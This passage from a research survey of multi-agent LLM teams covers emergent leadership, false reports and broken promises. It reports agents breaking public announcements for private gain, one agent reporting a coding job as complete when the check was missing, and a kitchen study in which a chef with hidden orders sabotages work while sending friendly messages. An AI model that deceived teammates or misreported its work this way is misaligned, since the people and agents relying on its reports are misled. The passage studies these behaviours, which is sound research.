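Someone who counted only orders, offers and reports would see all of these messages as teamwork, but several would send an agent to the wrong place or leave a job undone.

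In the elections, agents nominated others about five times as often as themselves, and elected leaders proposed somebody else for the next term. Agents occasionally gave a sensible reason for a vote, such as that Agent_2 had just found one of the missing items, but Guo and colleagues mostly could not tell reasoned votes from random ones. In one round, Agent_2 nominated Agent_1 for being the first to propose a search strategy, but Agent_1 had not proposed any.

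These models are far weaker than the ones in the October runs, so the sizes of the effects mean little now. The teams with elected leaders were the fastest of the GPT-4 teams, but they wrote twice as much as the leaderless ones. Approvals similarly added to the amount of writing in Civ50.

### What each explanation can account for

The needs of the task explain a good deal about which jobs appear. A Nether portal takes lava, flint and obsidian, so somebody has to fetch them. gyldenia also switched from collecting food to destroying crystals as the team's needs changed.

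Whether a team gets a leader may also depend on whether the task needs one. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) examined 707 runs in which copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B worked on problems in parallel and shared a forum, without assigned roles. In 149 of them, agents gave at least eight instructions to named teammates, but one agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only five. All five were small teams working on the same task, finding the hidden source of groundwater pollution. Each agent could submit only one answer every two minutes, so it was useful to have one agent schedule the attempts. In one of the five runs, agent 2 split up the work, settled disputes and gave each teammate a step in a relay, writing 31 of the 56 instructions. The team finished only fourth among ten teams of its size, so the leader brought no obvious advantage.

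A team's need for a job doesn't explain which agent takes it, because any of four identical agents could have smelted the iron. Differences in competence may not explain it in mixed teams either. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams did substantially worse than their best member even when the prompts told everyone who the expert was. Agents that don't defer to a known expert are unlikely to discover one and make it their leader.

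The simplest explanation for Ada's leadership is that Ada came first in the directory. If all 50 agents had been equally likely to lead, the first one listed would have had a 1 in 50 chance. Fifty copies of a model, each looking for an agent to report to, would plausibly tend to make the same choice from the same directory, much as the copies in Ballestero and colleagues' matching game picked the same city. Once the first reports arrived, Ada would have more information than any other agent and so would be the sensible one to ask.

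But Y Combinator noticed the pattern afterwards, and in only one run. Ada also comes first alphabetically among the colonists named in its report, and shares a name with Ada Lovelace, the mathematician often called the first programmer. Any of these could be why Ada received the messages. In the forum runs, the one leader that the researchers studied closely was agent 2, so an agent evidently doesn't have to be first to become a leader.

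Chance could determine who leads or takes which role when the agents have no other reason to choose. Language models' answers vary randomly, so janesick may simply have been the first to write down a plan. A small head start can then last. An agent that has already built a furnace and collected iron can make the next tool with the least work, and everybody can see in the shared notes who made the last one.

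Training can make such differences permanent. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) trained seven agents on Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if some players keep a river clean. Without any role labels, three agents became eaters with about 57 to 60 apples each, three became cleaners with none, and one barely moved. The game required some agents to clean, but which ones did so was presumably due to chance. In the same paper, a trained pair scored well on an Overcooked map where each chef could reach everything, but both chefs also delivered dishes when placed there alone, so the pair's good score may not reflect teamwork.

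Prompted agents aren't trained during a game, so copies of one model may stay much alike. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) had groups of agents discuss a fictional project in a chat, with prompts that gave each agent only its own nickname and those of the others. Judges labelled each message for behaviours such as leading or agreeing. On a scale where 1 means identical profiles, agents running on different models scored 0.56 and copies of one model scored 0.85. When the mixed groups saw real model names instead of neutral ones, their similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.77. The names affected behaviour, but most of the variety came from mixing models. Neither October run mixed models within a team.

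One agent in the mixed groups always crashed, which tested whether its teammates would cover its work. In 21 ordinary runs, they took over the work or redistributed it only five times. El Kandoussi describes this as built-in fault tolerance, which seems to overstate the result.

Roles may not last from one task to the next either. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) counted 5,006 different role names in its experiments with eight agents, which kept inventing new specialities for new tasks. Different names may describe the same kind of work, but the finding fits the idea that roles persist because of an agent's surroundings, such as the furnace and notes that a Minecraft agent keeps. An agent that starts a fresh task keeps nothing from the last one.

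Imitation of human teams best explains the form that roles take. Nothing in Minecraft requires a permit, a sole operator for bone meal or the reply "Copy that!" The invented campaign reason in Guo and colleagues' study and the orders their leaderless agents kept sending also suggest imitation. But imitation is hard to separate from need in the dragon run, because human players who share a Minecraft world often split up the food, iron and diamonds too, and the model's knowledge of what the run requires comes from text that such players wrote.

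Imitation also can't be the full explanation, because models that learned from broadly similar text produce different societies. Fortune (2026) describes a set of simulations in which Claude agents cast 98% of their votes in favor of proposals. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes in 15 days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed two, but their simulation ended after a week because they neglected their own survival. Later training, which shapes how a model behaves as an assistant, probably explains part of the difference.

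More than one of these explanations can be true. In the dragon run, the jobs could have come from what the task needed, and who took each one could have been chance. In Civ50, Ada could have been chosen because of directory order, and the idea of using ledgers and permits could have come from human writing about governments.

### Changing the names and rerunning the world

Two simple experiments would separate most of these causes. One is to shuffle the order of the directory while keeping each agent's name the same. The other is to restart the same world many times with the same prompts.

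| Explanation | If the directory order changes | If the same world runs again |
|---|---|---|
| Needs of the task | the same jobs appear | the same jobs appear, though different agents may do them |
| List order | whoever is now first leads | the same agent leads |
| Associations of a name | Ada leads from any position | the same agent leads |
| Chance that persists | position doesn't predict the leader | the leader changes between runs but stays the same within each |
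| Imitation of human teams | the same titles and procedures appear | the same titles and procedures appear, even where they are useless |

The directory test wouldn't need many colonies, because if position had no effect, the agent listed first would lead in two or more of ten runs less than 2% of the time. Giving the name Ada to a different agent in each run, regardless of that agent's position in the list, would show whether the name also matters.

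The roles in the dragon hunt formed early, so repeating only the first hour could test where they came from. The full run cost about $520, but an average hour cost about $19, so 20 repeats of the first hour would cost less than $400 at that rate. If janesick made the tools in all 20, the name or its place in the list of teammates must matter. If there was always a toolmaker but seldom the same one, that would suggest that the team's need for tools creates the role and chance decides who fills it.

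The last two rows of the table require changes to the world and the prompt. Researchers could start the colony with full chests of food. If a ration ledger still appeared, it would be imitation, since nobody would need it. They could also replace "build a thriving civilization" with a plain target, such as keeping all 50 players fed, and see whether the permits disappear.

Researchers could test whether chance differences between agents persist through their possessions or their notes by stopping a run after an hour and swapping two agents' inventories but not their notes. If janesick kept making tools without its iron and furnace, the notes on who does what would be maintaining its role. The role would have come from the equipment if bulicame took over as soon as it had the iron. DeepMind's server already saved its world every five minutes, so the researchers would mainly need to save the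 agents' text histories and memories at the same times.

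## Do agents do what they say, and what happens when one does not?

When a team divides up its work, each agent has to rely on what the others report. Wren can't check whether Otto has put iron in the chest at the base without walking there. A report can be false because an agent made a mistake, dropped a plan or is working against the team. The dragon run has two clear examples of mistakes.

### False reports without bad intentions

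Two minutes after auratian's program falsely announced success, auratian withdrew the message and explained that it came from "an unguarded script branch", meaning that the program had announced success without checking the result.

The agent janesick sent the other false report one second after burning to death with twelve portions of blaze powder. It told the team that it was coming back with all twelve. An agent is very unlikely to learn of its death and write a message in one second, so the message probably came from a program that was already running. Within three minutes, gyldenia pointed out the contradiction. It must have compared the message with other information, perhaps the server's log of deaths, so this correction is better evidence of attention to a teammate than a reply such as "Copy that!"

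Faldor and colleagues had encouraged this behaviour through general instructions to verify the result of each action and report honestly. A fifth agent, the Observer, checked the players' claims against the game's records for a separate report, but it never joined the game, so the players made both corrections themselves. The researchers don't say how many of the 229 chat messages were false, so we don't know what share of its errors the team caught.

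Agents that have nothing to check a report against may pass it on. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) put ten copies of Meta's small Llama 2 model on a 50-by-50 grid for 100 steps. At every step, each agent messaged any others within five squares, summarized its situation for its own memory and chose a move.

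The grid was empty, but the agents began to mention a cave, a hill, a treasure and trees. These inventions spread among agents close enough to exchange messages. The cave and the hill appeared in one cluster, and the treasure and the trees in another. The agents were copies of one model, which could explain why several of them would invent the same cave independently, but not why different clusters favoured different inventions.

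An agent's prompt gave its name, coordinates, memory and any messages from nearby agents, but no description of its surroundings. An agent that read about a cave therefore couldn't find out that there wasn't one, and it could mention the cave in the summary it carried into the next step. Llama 2 is also far weaker than the model in the dragon run, so the experiment doesn't show how readily current agents would believe in the cave.

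### How often actions match announcements

Agents nearly always carry out a decision they have just stated when they have no reason to deviate. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), language models played poker and stated each decision on a labelled line before giving the command. The command contradicted the stated decision 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

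Wang also tried a cruder method, a program that searched the models' reasoning for phrases such as "should raise". It flagged contradictions in 26% of Haiku's decisions and 22% of Gemini's. Most were false alarms, because the reasoning often covers several moves before the model chooses one, and the program picked out the wrong one. Studies of team chat could overcount broken promises in the same way.

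The poker agents wrote the decision and the command in a single answer. Heo and colleagues used separate model calls for chat and action in their kitchen, which gives a chef's words and actions more chance to diverge. Even so, when the whole team was cooperative, the chef whose behaviour they checked contradicted its latest message in only 1.8% of the relevant steps. The check covers only the moments just after a message, so it doesn't show whether chefs keep promises about later work.

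Longer agreements break more often. In Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, two agents share a supply of materials, and each has private projects that need particular combinations of them. Each agent can send up to five messages, then both order materials at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any material, neither earns anything.

A language model labelled the transcripts and found an abandoned agreement in 17% of the 2,880 rounds, and in 42% of the rounds where orders exceeded supply. Its labels matched those of human annotators only moderately well. In some cases, the agent that had proposed a split worked out a new one in its private notes without mentioning its proposal. In others, it noticed a more profitable order and placed that instead.

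When Yao and colleagues showed both agents each other's projects from the start, the share of rounds with an abandoned agreement hardly changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%. So a lack of information was not the main reason the agents broke their agreements. Despite the broken agreements, pairs whose projects conflicted most earned 63% of the best possible joint reward with messages and 18% without.

Depending on their incentives, agents can break anywhere from none to nearly all of their announcements. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents in groups of five wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted, for ten rounds of each game. Across three models and six games, the share of announcements they broke ranged from 0% to 98.6%.

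One of these games resembles teamwork, because everyone's reward depends on the member who makes the least effort. In that game, Claude Opus 4.6 always did what it announced, while GPT-5.2 broke 15% of its announcements, mostly in the early rounds. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, where each diner gains by ordering expensive food at the others' cost. Where agents broke their announcements most often, they had nearly always described the deviation in their private plans.

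Agents can go back on an announcement without hurting anyone. In the same restaurant game, agents running on Llama-4-Maverick said they would order expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and all five ended up better off than if everyone had ordered the expensive meal.

Agents with a common goal also fail to keep promises. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents each add a feature to their own copy of the same software, with a message channel between them, and the harness then merges their work. *CooperBench* reviewed 50 failed attempts and attributed 32% of them to agents that hadn't done what they promised. One agent said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported the job as complete, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner couldn't verify the claim because it couldn't see the other agent's copy, whereas gyldenia could consult the game's records. The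 32% is a share of failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often agents break their promises.

### One bad chef in a team of four

Heo and colleagues built their kitchen to study a teammate whose messages stay cooperative while its actions do not. All four chefs ran on GPT-5.4 mini. In three quarters of the 720 episodes, Player2, which normally fetches tomatoes, had hidden orders to misbehave in one of three ways:

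- The *reneger* agrees to do a task and then does a different one.
- The *misallocator* does its own job but keeps taking over parts of its teammates' jobs.
- The *disruptor* keeps to its job and its word, but leaves ingredients in inconvenient places, so that the others lose time fetching them.

Each kind misbehaved in about 30% of the relevant steps. The other chefs could only reorganize their own work around Player2, because the harness kept Player2's hidden orders in force whatever they wrote. Unlike players on the good side in Avalon, they weren't told that a teammate might be working against them.

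The disruptor's hidden orders went only to the model call that chose its actions. The call that wrote its messages had the same prompt as any honest chef's, so the disruptor sent friendly messages without being told to deceive.

The table gives the results with the ordinary chat prompt, averaged over three kitchen layouts. The third column shows the number of actions taken before a teammate first mentioned a problem. Each episode allowed at most 250 actions.

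| Player2 | Soups served | First mention of a problem | A teammate named Player2 | One message named Player2 and described the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 7.4 | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| Reneger | 6.0 | action 47 | 90% | 61% |
| Misallocator | 6.3 | action 42 | 88% | 54% |
| Disruptor | 4.7 | action 77 | 97% | 31% |

Only the disruptor significantly reduced output in all three layouts. The reneger did so in one and the misallocator in none. In the layout where everything is close together, the misallocator's extra work was often useful.

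A teammate can spot a broken promise by comparing Player2's last message with its next action. Spotting a misallocator requires comparing what several chefs are doing with what they are supposed to do. A disruptor is even harder to spot, because the effect of its action appears several steps later. A chef waiting for sliced tomatoes can see that there are none, but can't see that Player2 earlier left a tomato on the wrong table.

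The high naming rates are weaker evidence of detection than they seem. The harness requires a chef to address one teammate by name whenever it prompts that chef to speak. If tomatoes are missing, Player2 is the obvious one to address, whether or not it has done anything wrong. Heo and colleagues coded the messages only in episodes with a misbehaving chef, so they don't report how often teammates would have blamed an innocent Player2. Teammates named the disruptor most often even though it was the hardest to diagnose, which suggests many of these messages were ordinary requests for tomatoes.

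Messages that also describe the problem are more informative. With the reneger, one chef told Player2 that the tomatoes were already in the pot and said it would go and serve. This corrected the team's understanding of the kitchen and changed the chef's own plan. In nearly half of the corrections in the reneger episodes, the speaker likewise took on work itself instead of giving Player2 an order. With the misallocator, the chefs first adjusted their own roles and only later told Player2 which tasks to leave alone. With the disruptor, they mostly repeated themselves. In 64 of 90 episodes, they made the same request at least twice without adding new information.

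Recovery followed the same order. After a teammate first mentioned a problem, soup production increased most clearly in teams with the reneger, less reliably in teams with the misallocator and hardly at all in teams with the disruptor. Heo and colleagues conclude that a team recovers when a single message names the culprit and describes what is wrong, because the game leaves no time for a follow-up question.

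That is plausible, but three kinds of misbehaviour are too few to establish it. The disruptor also did the most damage throughout the episode, which would have made recovery harder whatever the chefs wrote. In the direct comparison, episodes with at least one such message averaged only 0.2 to 0.5 more soups than all the episodes in which Player2 was named by a teammate.

### The price of watching each other

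Heo and colleagues tested whether telling the chefs to look for the culprit would help them say who was causing a problem. In half of the episodes, they used a stronger prompt that told the cooperative chefs to name the teammate responsible, describe the problem and give an instruction to fix it, all in one message. They compared the two prompts in 30 matched pairs of episodes for each kind of behaviour.

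| Player2 | Soups with the ordinary prompt | Soups with the stronger prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The stronger prompt helped most against the disruptor, but it cost a fully cooperative team three soups out of eight. Whether it is worthwhile therefore depends on how often a team contains a disruptor. If p is that probability and the other teams are cooperative, the stronger prompt breaks even when

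```
p × (4.8 − 2.7) = (1 − p) × (8.0 − 5.0)
p = 3.0 / 5.1 = 0.59
```

So the extra vigilance is worthwhile only if at least about 59% of teams have a disruptor. If all three kinds of misbehaviour are equally likely, the threshold rises to 73%.

The stronger prompt's benefit to the disruptor's team is also less certain than its harm to the cooperative team. In the results for all three layouts, the disruptor's team averaged 4.7 soups with the ordinary prompt rather than 2.7, and the cooperative team averaged 7.4 rather than 8.0. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Measured against these averages, the stronger prompt would gain the disruptor's team only 0.1 soups, for an average of 4.8, while the cooperative team would still lose 2.4.

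The stronger prompt also lists the experiment's three kinds of misbehaviour as possible causes of trouble: role takeovers, mismatches between chat and action, and badly placed items. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this hint, which a real team facing an unknown fault wouldn't have.

Each correction takes up the speaker's time and can make its recipient drop one task for another. Most small delays, such as a chef waiting a moment for a free chopping board, would resolve themselves. Heo and colleagues report that chefs with the stronger prompt treated these delays as a teammate's failure and issued corrections that nobody needed. At the ordinary rate of eight soups in 180 seconds, three lost soups amount to more than a minute of the whole team's work. The researchers infer from the chat logs that the corrections caused this loss, but they don't count the interruptions.

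The comparison of models is consistent with this. The full-size GPT-5.4 served slightly fewer soups than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini in every condition, apparently because it spent more of its time deliberating in chat.

Communication also uses up limited time in *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026). An episode in either of its two game worlds can end when a real-time limit runs out, and time spent reasoning, writing messages or waiting counts towards that limit. A message sends its recipient back to planning, and the characters don't move again until every agent has a plan, so one message can hold up the whole team. *COOP²* therefore adds a program that opens a discussion only when it predicts that a group's plans will fail, for instance because too few agents will be in the right place. The program then blocks further discussions of that task for a while. Teams completed more tasks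 with this program, although the discussions took extra messages and decisions.

The software agents in *CooperBench* spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise the agents' success rate. The agents usually agreed on who would edit which lines, but not always on what the new code should do.

### How far the kitchen results extend

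Heo and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other GPT-5.4 models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With every model, the disruptor did the most damage and took the longest to be noticed. But these checks used only the ordinary prompt, so the finding that closer monitoring hurts a cooperative team comes from GPT-5.4 mini alone.

A smaller check varied which chef misbehaved, with 15 episodes for each position. Teammates noticed the disruptor after 72 to 77 actions when it was Player1 or Player2, but only after 118 to 138 when it was Player3 or Player4. Player3 and Player4 are supposed to help the others early in the game, so their interference looks like help. The naming rates of 88% and above come only from teams in which Player2 was the disruptor.

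All the episodes took place in one game and lasted three minutes. Gyldenia had the same amount of time to notice the contradiction in janesick's report, but in a run that lasted more than 27 hours. In a longer game, a team could ask follow-up questions, and a correction that takes a minute could save an hour. The culprit was also following orders to misbehave from the start of the episode, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents turn against their team unprompted or how a team would respond if a reliable teammate started misbehaving halfway through.

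### When to trust a teammate

The kitchen experiment suggests that agents adjust to evidence about each other, but unevenly. They took over work from a chef that broke its promises, but repeated useless requests to one that misplaced ingredients. With the stronger prompt, they also corrected teammates that had done nothing wrong.

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) measured this more precisely using 324 written scenarios. In each, a model made three decisions about whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work, help it or take over. Every option had a stated cost, so they could calculate the best choice.

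They also gave the models 36 pairs of histories that differed in how the partner had performed or in the rules behind its performance. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choice exactly when it should have in all 36 pairs, but both choices were the best available in only 86% of them. In one pair, the cheapest contract was right for a partner that had succeeded, and a contract that rewards performance was right for one that had failed. Sonnet correctly chose more protection after the failure than after the success, but it paid for too much both times. It chose the performance contract after the success and an even more protective one after the failure.

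Most models also tested their partners too often. In 32 scenarios where the best first move was not to test the partner, Sonnet paid for a test in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. One such test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Across all seven models, more than half of the unnecessary tests couldn't have improved a later decision.

The software agents in *CooperBench* tended to make the opposite mistake. The researchers attributed 42% of the failures they read to agents ignoring work their partners had clearly announced. They suspect that training teaches models to doubt claims they can't verify, which is sensible with a stranger but unhelpful with a partner whose work they can't see.

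Agents can avoid both mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of Chu and Huang's scenarios and seldom ran a needless check. Those scenarios stated the partner's likely performance and what the agent would give up to run each check. In a kitchen game or Minecraft, an agent would have to estimate both while the game continued.
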